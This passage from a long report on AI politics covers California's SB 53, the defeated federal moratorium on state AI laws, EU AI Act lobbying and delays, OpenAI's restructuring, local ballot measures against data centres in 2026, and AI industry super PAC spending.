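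Industry opposition is probably why SB 53 lacks the audits, shutdown requirement and larger fines that campaigners sought in SB 1047. But they probably would not have got SB 53 without first fighting for SB 1047, because its veto led to the expert report that the same legislator used to try again. Since January 2026, the attorney general has been able to fine a large developer for breaking the safety policy it publishes under SB 53, though the developer still decides most of what it promises in that policy.

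### The attempt to bar state AI laws

While California was debating SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

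People who agreed on little else opposed the AI moratorium. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists conservative commentators, faith groups, unions and more than 100 groups that campaign for consumers and children. StateScoop describes letters from 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 legislators from all 50 states. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to Congress.

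Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium clause, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Their opposition mattered because Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so the other 47 senators needed only four Republicans to remove the clause. Those four could cite letters from Republican governors and claim to be defending their states when they opposed the White House on this clause.

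Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, first tried to make it easier to accept. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful* (2025) reports that the Senate version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding. Cruz agreed on five years and a list of exemptions with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The exemptions would not have protected state rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

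The moratorium had more support than the lopsided vote suggests, since even Cruz voted against it once he had lost. He said that his compromise with Blackburn could have passed easily but that "outside interests" opposed it. If he was right, the campaign had a large influence. But civil society shares the credit with governors and attorneys general, who were also defending their own powers.

The Senate vote did not settle the matter, because the White House and its allies in Congress kept trying other methods:

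| When | What they tried | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states over AI laws and withhold some broadband money | The Justice Department had challenged Colorado's law |
| March 2026 | A White House outline for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress had not enacted it |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | 203 state legislators had objected |
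| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, with a narrower limit on state laws | One of its two authors was rewriting it |

The threat of a lawsuit can persuade a state to weaken its own law, even though an executive order cannot repeal it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version lost many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

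The White House also lobbied Utah's legislature directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill similar to SB 53, and a committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In Connecticut, the companies' trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

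CCIA's best argument is that conflicting state laws can make compliance very difficult. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in December that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts may be especially expensive for small companies.

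CCIA's estimate of pre-emption's benefits is less convincing. The group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the calculation rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

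Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the three-year freeze on state AI laws in a draft bill. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new requirements for developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

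Trahan has since proposed that the federal law act as a floor. If it required developers to report an incident within 15 days, a state could keep a 5-day deadline, but the federal deadline would replace a 30-day one. It is unclear whether a state law that set a shorter deadline but covered fewer types of incident would count as more protective, or who would decide.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Trump could veto any resulting bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally overrides state AI laws, and campaigners have a better chance of keeping it that way than of passing a strong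 national law.

### What companies and campaigners wanted from the EU

Campaigners in Europe wanted more EU regulation of AI. The European Commission consulted the public in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, and received 1,216 responses. Political scientists analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU, about 40% of which were businesses or business associations. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about the risks of AI and six about possible mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. A score of 5 meant "very important".

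| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else, but on average they still rated the requirements as important. Technology companies wanted about the same level of strictness as other businesses. The gap between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, perhaps because companies there had more to gain from looser rules and other organisations had seen more problems.

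A questionnaire answer commits a company to little, so a business can support human oversight in principle and still lobby for a definition that exempts its product. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. The consultation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the responses are weak evidence of how companies would react to rules on general-purpose models. In 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the European Parliament's version of the Act would hold Europe back.

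Rights groups were more specific about what they wanted. CIVICUS describes a coalition of 150 groups that worked together on the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. They got part of most of what they asked for:

| What rights groups asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| A full ban on identifying people by their faces or bodies in public spaces | A ban on live identification by police, with exceptions such as terrorist threats; police may search recorded footage under conditions |
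| A ban on predicting crime with AI | A ban only if the prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| A ban on emotion recognition | A ban at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| A study of the effect on people's rights before any high-risk use | Required of public bodies and some companies, such as banks that assess credit |
| A public register of high-risk uses | A register, but police and migration entries are not public |
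| A way for people to complain | A right to complain to a national authority |

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the studies of people's rights, the right to complain or a ban on emotion recognition, so campaigners probably influenced these parts of the Act. The European Parliament, where they had allies, voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live facial recognition in public. National governments insisted on the exceptions for police and border control, so interior ministries had more to do with the campaigners' most serious defeats than AI companies did.

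Companies had more influence over the rules on general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two experts in Wei and colleagues' study separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have benefited it. The final Act kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable models, but exempted open-source developers from some of them.

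Campaigners then suffered a setback when the EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. CIVICUS blames pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration for the proposal. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also not ready, which gave the Commission another reason to propose the delay.

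The delayed rules may still take effect unchanged, and the amending law also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. But for at least another 16 months, people whom AI systems reject for jobs or loans will have to rely on older laws, and companies will have more time to ask for further changes. Few of the groups that spent years working on the Act can afford to keep lawyers in Brussels until 2028.

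### OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners can sometimes use existing law. When OpenAI planned to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent, campaigners turned to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based. Both already had power over charities, and both states require a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case was to benefit humanity.

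A coalition of California foundations and nonprofits, later called EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2025. By April more than 50 organisations had joined. The coalition asked him to stop OpenAI's restructuring and make the company transfer the value of its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Separately, former OpenAI employees and several Nobel laureates asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to keep the company under nonprofit control.

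On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The chairman said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. His statement is unusually direct evidence of civic influence, although OpenAI might have credited civic leaders out of politeness. The attorneys general had the leverage, because OpenAI could not safely restructure while either of them might sue to stop it. Campaigners gave them legal arguments and a reason to think the public would support them.

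The two officials agreed to a restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its main terms were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company.
- The Foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and could receive more if the share price rises enough.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
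- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than a voluntary commitment, because the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. But EyesOnOpenAI did not get the independent nonprofits it had asked for. Almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. The terms require only a few of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board. They also apply only to OpenAI.

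In November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking to freeze the development of new models. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which will be difficult for the nonprofits if the catastrophe they fear has not happened. An attorney general can sue under the same law without showing such a loss. The nonprofits may therefore achieve more by persuading one to sue than through their own case.

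### Whether companies accepted the rules or shaped them

OpenAI and Anthropic have become more willing to support state laws. In 2026 both backed two California laws on outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. The version of SB 813 that legislators debated in 2025 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and an early draft gave developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors register with the state and to let people report auditors' misconduct.

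One explanation is that public pressure left the companies little choice. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it could still hope to avoid regulation. That hope became less realistic after the Senate rejected the moratorium and California passed SB 53. The incidents of summer 2026 then made it harder to argue that developers could check their own models. On this view, in 2026 campaigners got companies to accept a form of the outside checks that California had left out of SB 53 a year earlier.

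The other explanation is that companies support laws they have already made harmless. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish the kind of safety policy they had written anyway. Private certification could also suit them, especially if they can choose a lenient certifier or use the certificate as a defence in court. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said large companies may want the law to copy their existing practice, so that they spend little on compliance while their competitors have to catch up.

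The two explanations can apply to different stages of the same law. Campaigners have had most influence over whether states could regulate AI at all, and companies have had most over details such as the size of a fine, as Schattschneider's view of narrow conflicts would predict. The EU's delay does not fit this pattern well, since campaigners publicised it widely and still lost.

A company's endorsement of a law is better evidence that it accepted a rule if the law requires the company to do something expensive that it was not already doing. By that test, Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of pressure. The evidence on SB 813 and AB 1405 will depend on whether developers must hire auditors who can publish damaging findings, and whether developers can replace those auditors afterwards.

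## Local votes and permits for data centres

AI companies can lobby against a law for years, but they need data centres to train their models, and those need permission to be built. In the United States, this usually includes approval from a local zoning body, whose members depend on residents' votes. In some places, residents can also write a ban and put it on the ballot. E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* reports that opponents have a better chance of influencing local decisions than state ones, and that varying local rules make projects slower and more expensive.

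In 2026 residents used this power often and nearly always won, but so far they have delayed only a small share of the computing capacity that AI companies expect.

### Upper Sandusky, Ohio

Upper Sandusky is a city of about 6,600 people in the farmland of north-west Ohio. In June 2026 its planning commission heard a proposal from Smartland Energy to build a gas power plant for about $300 million and a data centre for about $600 million on about 146 acres at the northern edge of town. According to Huffman's *Big Tech Wants a Data Center in My Rural Ohio Community*, the data centre might use up to 100,000 gallons of water a day. Smartland said it would not strain the water supply or raise residents' electricity costs. The company asked the city to treat both buildings as similar to the factories that the zoning rules already allowed there.

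Angela Huffman, whose family farms about 10 miles away, runs Farm Action, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration in agriculture. Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* describes how she and other residents organised. One resident posted a local newspaper's story about the plan on Facebook, where people shared it hundreds of times, and a group opposing the project grew to about 700 members. Residents filled public meetings and requested government records. Smartland withdrew its zoning request but kept looking for support and held an information event at a church.

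On 6 July the city council unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium on data centres. Residents had asked for 12 months, and many wanted a permanent measure. Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide campaign, gave them free help drafting an amendment to the city's charter to ban any data centre that drew more than 25 megawatts.

The campaign almost missed the ballot. Officials had told the organisers that they needed 155 valid signatures, and on 3 August they handed in 301. The election board accepted only 192, and the organisers then learned that the charter required 212. Two days later, with hours left before the deadline, they submitted another 50, of which 37 were valid:

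192 + 37 = 229

That was 17 more than they needed. On 3 November the amendment passed by 1,893 votes to 568, or nearly 77%.

Smartland wrote on Facebook that it respected the result and would discuss what to do next. Evans (2026), in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, reads this as an apparent admission that the project will not go ahead in the city. It could still be built nearby, because the ban applies only within the city limits and some of the surrounding townships have little zoning. Residents are now working with people in the townships.

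The project might have failed even without opposition. Smartland planned to build the power plant first and sell the electricity to a data-centre company, but had not yet chosen one. It withdrew its zoning request months before the vote, so the meetings in June and July probably did more to stop this proposal than the ballot. The ballot matters more for future proposals, because the council can let a moratorium lapse but needs voters' approval to repeal a charter amendment.

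Many of Ohio's measures use the 25-megawatt limit. According to National Law Review (2026), it roughly separates what the public thinks of as a normal data centre from large technology companies' enormous campuses. Critics doubt that it has a clear technical basis. The limit would exclude most of a typical AI campus, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of those would fall under the limit.

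### The recall in Piqua

In November 2025, the city commission of Piqua, in western Ohio, approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on 600 acres of city land. It used an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Residents organised after the approval, and one voter said it felt as though the commission had done it "sneakily".

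In Piqua, 67% of voters approved a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and more than 70% voted to recall three of the city's five commissioners, according to unofficial results reported in WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026).

Some accounts of the recall say that a mayor and two council members lost their seats and others say that three commissioners did, but both refer to Mayor James Vetter, Vice Mayor Frank DeBrosse and William Walker. Tom's Hardware wrongly says they lost their seats for supporting bans on data centres, when local reports agree that they had supported Meta's project. The recall was also legally separate from the vote on the ban. WYSO's *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (2026) explains that residents filed their petition on 10 September and that the charter required an election 40 to 60 days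 later, so the recall fell on the same day as the midterms but had its own ballot.

Voters removed the three officials who had approved the data centre, and their successors took office in late November. The commission chose Paul Simmons, who had voted against the data centre, as mayor. But Meta's project is still under way, and the city says it does not know whether the ban applies to it. Voters will decide on another amendment to the same part of the charter on 2 February 2027, according to WHIO-TV's *ELECTION 2026* (2026).

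### The votes of 3 November 2026

National Law Review counts 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states that day, the largest group so far. Voters chose restriction in 40 of them. More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions rather than with elected officials, according to the news site Capital B.

Many of the measures fell well short of a ban. In the village of Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters supported requiring data centres that accept tax incentives to take out a bond guaranteeing the local tax revenue they promise. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four parcels of land. Several towns in Maine adopted 180-day pauses. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, notes that some measures only advised officials to restrict data centres.

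Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, which has 940 residents, declined to add an extra review for industrial projects. Evans describes Harwood as the one place that welcomed data centres, but the vote was only about the extra review.

Other publications give different totals:

| Source | Measures | Decided for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | 41 | 40 |
| Common Dreams | 44 | 43 |
| Tom's Hardware, first tracker | 45 | 39 won or leading, 5 without results |
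| Tom's Hardware, second tracker | 46 | 44 won or leading |
| Evans | 47 | 44, with 2 undecided |

Some of the totals date from election night or soon after, when officials were still counting votes. Journalists also counted different things. Ohio had 21 questions in 18 municipalities, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). Wilmington's four parcels would account for the whole difference if each was a separate question. Counting those four as one would also change Common Dreams' 43 out of 44 to 40 out of 41, though this may be a coincidence, as neither publication explains its method.

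Counts of these measures also depend on their scope. Ballotpedia's *Local ballot measure elections in 2026* (2026) lists at least five data-centre measures for the whole year, because it mostly covers large cities, state capitals, California and Virginia. Some measures asked voters to permit a data centre, so a count of measures that "passed" can miss places where residents won by voting no. Despite these differences, the result was lopsided by every count.

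### How much computing capacity residents have delayed

In the most widely quoted estimate, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts data-centre construction, found that local restrictions have delayed 2.3 gigawatts of data centres, while developers expect to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), the firm's analysts and AI agents checked each active restriction against the records of thousands of projects and found three projects that would probably open late.

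2.3 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.06

The delayed capacity equals about 6% of what SemiAnalysis expects in 2027. New York's statewide pause accounts for 0.8 gigawatts of it, so local restrictions alone delay 1.5 gigawatts, or about 4% of the expected capacity. The share would be lower still if some of the delayed projects were due to open after 2027. But the estimate leaves out a pause in Texas and predates the November votes.

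*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy research company Rystad Energy, reaches a similar conclusion. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts of capacity for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad expects them to complete 121. It estimates that pauses will delay about 1 to 3 gigawatts, depending mostly on Texas. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, but most of that would still open by the end of 2030. Ordinary slow construction delays far more, nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects from projects planned for 2027 and 2028.

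Other estimates make local opposition look much more powerful. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, adds up the value of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its first report was *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a later figure, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a larger total for early 2026. Sightline Climate, a data company, counted delayed projects worldwide, whatever the cause, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

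| Estimate | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years before its first report | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| Tom's Hardware | First four months of 2026 | More than 75 projects worth $130 billion blocked |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 projects worth $68 billion blocked or delayed |
| Axios, from Sightline Climate | 2026 | Up to half of projects worldwide could be late |

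These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. A total of "blocked or delayed" projects counts a campus that opens late the same as one that never opens. It also includes proposals that might never have gone ahead anyway. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes a large oversupply of early-stage projects, many without financing, grid-connection studies or equipment orders. Proposals waiting to connect to American grids now total more than 1,000 gigawatts. Residents who defeat such a proposal keep a data centre out of their town, but they may not reduce the computing power AI companies end up with. Smartland's plan could add $900 million to a total of blocked projects even though Smartland had no data-centre company to build for.

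The estimates from SemiAnalysis and Rystad are therefore better guides to the effect on AI. They may still miss projects that developers never propose because they expect opposition. Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio, thought this deterrence was the larger risk to the industry, but guessed that it would change where companies build more than how much they build.

### Why most projects escape

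A moratorium usually freezes new applications, so it doesn't affect projects that already have permits, as most of the largest projects due in 2027 do. SemiAnalysis found that 22 of the expected 38 gigawatts were in buildings already under construction, and that developers had financed most of the rest and begun work on the sites. Looking further ahead, Rystad finds that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval.

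Developers who have approval can often claim vested rights, a legal protection against rules that a government adopts later. States differ on how far along a project must be to qualify. In Trenton, Ohio, Amazon had begun a 250-megawatt data centre before voters adopted a 25-megawatt limit. WVXU's *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton* (2026) reports that the lawyer who helped draft the limit thinks it applies to Amazon's project. The city says Amazon can carry on because it has permits.

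It is hard to overturn a permit by ballot, though residents might prefer to do so. When people in Trenton first asked for a vote, the city's attorney said it was "highly unlikely" that an administrative decision could go to one, according to the Journal-News article *Could a data center in Trenton be put to a public vote?* They proposed a general rule for the charter instead, but had to go to the Ohio Supreme Court to get it on the ballot, and by then Amazon was building.

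In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring voter approval for tax financing districts above $10 million. The city was the first in America to pass a measure of this kind. According to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, however, the rule covers only future incentives, and Vantage, OpenAI and Oracle are still building a $15 billion AI campus there.

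A city that changes its rules after a developer has submitted plans may also have to pay for doing so. Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June because a moratorium and new zoning rules had made its proposed data centre ineligible after it submitted a site plan. The company has offered the city $50 million to settle and allow the project. If Urbana refuses and loses in court, it could owe more than $100 million. Urbana's voters approved a 7.5-megawatt limit anyway, and the council has postponed its decision on the settlement three times.

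Projects that have no permits yet can move. Amazon had wanted Trenton to annex 600 acres for a second data centre, but it could apply to the neighbouring townships instead. SpaceX planned a data centre in Brownsville, Texas, on land that the city had removed from its limits, so the city's moratorium did not apply to it. Michigan has 45 local moratoria and almost no planned projects in the places they cover. A moratorium works best when it is adopted early and the developer is committed to the site. One Pennsylvania township adopted a moratorium before the developer NorthPoint had filed for the exception it needed, which pushed local approval back to 2027, and NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

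### When states step in

A state can override differences between towns' rules on data centres by pausing construction everywhere. New York, Texas, Pennsylvania and Oregon each did something like this within two months in summer 2026. Of the four, Texas matters most to AI companies because so many of them are building there.

In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the Texas grid and stopped new connections until it was done. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits as well. In October campaigners noticed that the regulator's automated system was still approving some construction permits, and the regulator shut it down.

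Abbott lost his seat on 3 November. Two weeks later, after a 57-day pause, the regulator resumed its permit reviews because the grid operator had told it that the collection of information on how data centres affect communities was finished. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the operator had not published its findings, which are due on 10 December. At least one permit followed quickly, for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January until legislators pass stricter rules, which gives developers a reason to file for permits before she takes office.

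Other governors have also kept control of these decisions. Maine legislators passed a pause of more than a year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. In New York, where the legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a pause that she can revoke herself.

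States can also overrule towns that reject data centres, because cities and counties get their power over land from the state. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) found legislatures considering both bills to pre-empt local moratoria and bills to permit them. Conserve Ohio hopes to make its 25-megawatt limit harder to overrule by putting it into the state constitution through a statewide vote in 2027. Ohio has more than 200 data-centre projects planned or under construction, so a statewide limit could affect AI companies much more than 18 municipal votes, though developers could still build in Indiana or Pennsylvania.

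The most durable change may be financial. Utilities increasingly make data centres commit to paying for grid capacity for more than a decade and put up security in advance. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt for contracts signed from January 2027. For a 250-megawatt data centre that could mean:

250 × $1.5 million = $375 million

Amazon can afford that more easily than a speculative developer with no customer. Rystad expects such rules to outlast the pauses because both parties support them. But the rules mostly burden projects that Rystad already doubted would be built.

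### Earlier bans on facial recognition

Cities had banned a use of AI before. San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland, Boston and more than a dozen other places soon did the same. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

These bans have a mixed record. New Orleans adopted one in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 as officials worried about violent crime. Virginia loosened its statewide restrictions the same year. Elsewhere the bans stayed in force, but police found ways around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked officers from other forces to run searches for them.

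Limits on data centres are harder to evade than bans on facial recognition. A police officer can get around a ban by emailing a photograph to the next county for a search there, but a company cannot hide a 250-megawatt building. The bans restrict how a city's own staff use AI, while software developers can keep improving their products and selling them elsewhere. Limits on data centres restrict the supply of computing power without regulating how anyone uses it.

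### What the voters objected to

Data Center Watch found that opponents of data centres mainly cite higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. In Piqua and Upper Sandusky, residents also resented how little say they had. Most opponents are not trying to slow the development of advanced AI. National Law Review's summary of the November measures covers electricity, size, land, tax incentives and public consent, but not how companies train or test their models.

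National polls are harder to interpret. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so people worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as people worried about human extinction. Some politicians link the two issues deliberately. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop data-centre construction until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

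The 40 victories do not show that voters support AI regulation. Data centres also run video streaming and office software, and a limit in megawatts applies equally to all of these uses. A town can block a data centre, but it cannot make OpenAI test a model before release or give an outside evaluator access.

The votes have not yet greatly reduced the supply of computing power. They have delayed, rather than cancelled, about 6% of a year's new capacity. If they did cause a serious shortage, the motives behind them would matter less, because a frontier developer short of computers has to slow down regardless of why people voted. The votes have also led to a network of people who know how to get a measure onto a ballot. This network could be useful to campaigners, and officials in cities the size of Piqua now have a reason to fear it.

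But companies can meet many of these residents' demands without changing anything about AI. The day after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "good actor pledge", in which its members promised to operate openly and not to drain local power and water. The pledge is voluntary and residents have reason to distrust it, but a developer that did pay for its own electricity and keep the noise down would remove much of the case against its data centre. Huffman told Evans that she does not oppose AI or development in general, and that there would have been less resistance if the terms had been fairer from the start, so campaigners who want to pause frontier models cannot assume that she would join them.

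## Elections, campaign money and who pays for advocacy

Voters in Piqua removed three officials over one data centre, but members of Congress seldom lose their seats over a single issue. Public opinion on AI pressures them only if they expect it to win or lose them votes. In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference in Brussels that she agreed with the group but needed to see more public support.

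### How money can cancel out public opinion

Even a large majority of worried voters may have little influence. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 200,000 of them worry about AI. Nearly all of them will still vote for their usual party. Suppose also that 2% of voters choose a candidate over AI and would otherwise have split evenly. A candidate who wins three-quarters of them by promising regulation improves her margin by:

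300,000 × 0.02 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 3,000 votes

That is 1% of the vote, enough to decide a close election but not a safe seat. A safe seat is usually decided in the primary, in which a party's supporters choose its candidate. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they cannot choose between the candidates by party, so advertising can have more effect.

Most of this advertising money comes from super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The cryptocurrency industry provided a model in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

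A super PAC can discourage legislators from supporting AI laws without changing anyone's mind about the technology. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, advertisements paid for by the AI and crypto industries only occasionally mentioned AI or crypto (Fortune, 2026). Instead, they featured promises to fight the Trump administration. In Texas, an advertisement praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Voters may not know why a group is paying for such advertisements, but other politicians do. A legislator who could gain 3,000 votes by supporting an AI law may drop it if she expects to lose 5,000 to attacks on another part of her record.

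The threat of campaign spending costs very little if it works, because the money doesn't have to be spent. A group may not even need to have the money yet. In April 2026 the largest AI influence network, Leading the Future, announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount raised at more than $75 million, so the larger figure probably included money that had been promised but not yet received.

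### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its main donors. OpenAI has said Brockman gave in a personal capacity, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026).

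Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Both networks have a separate arm for each party, which lets them run advertisements supporting Democrats and Republicans under different names. The spending and results below come from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished shortly after the election.

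| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| How many of them won | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

These totals are larger than the amounts in federal records. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million spent by all AI super PACs on 68 congressional seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The networks' own totals may include state elections and issue advertising. Some of Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the Intercept's finding that the super PAC routed more than $30 million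 through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The networks disagree less about pre-emption than their advertisements suggest. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson accepts that pre-emption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. In Florida both networks supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First praised his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption. Donalds won after endorsing the state regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose.

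### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers, and was running in a Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the Act's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final law but opposed Bores for wanting the stronger version.

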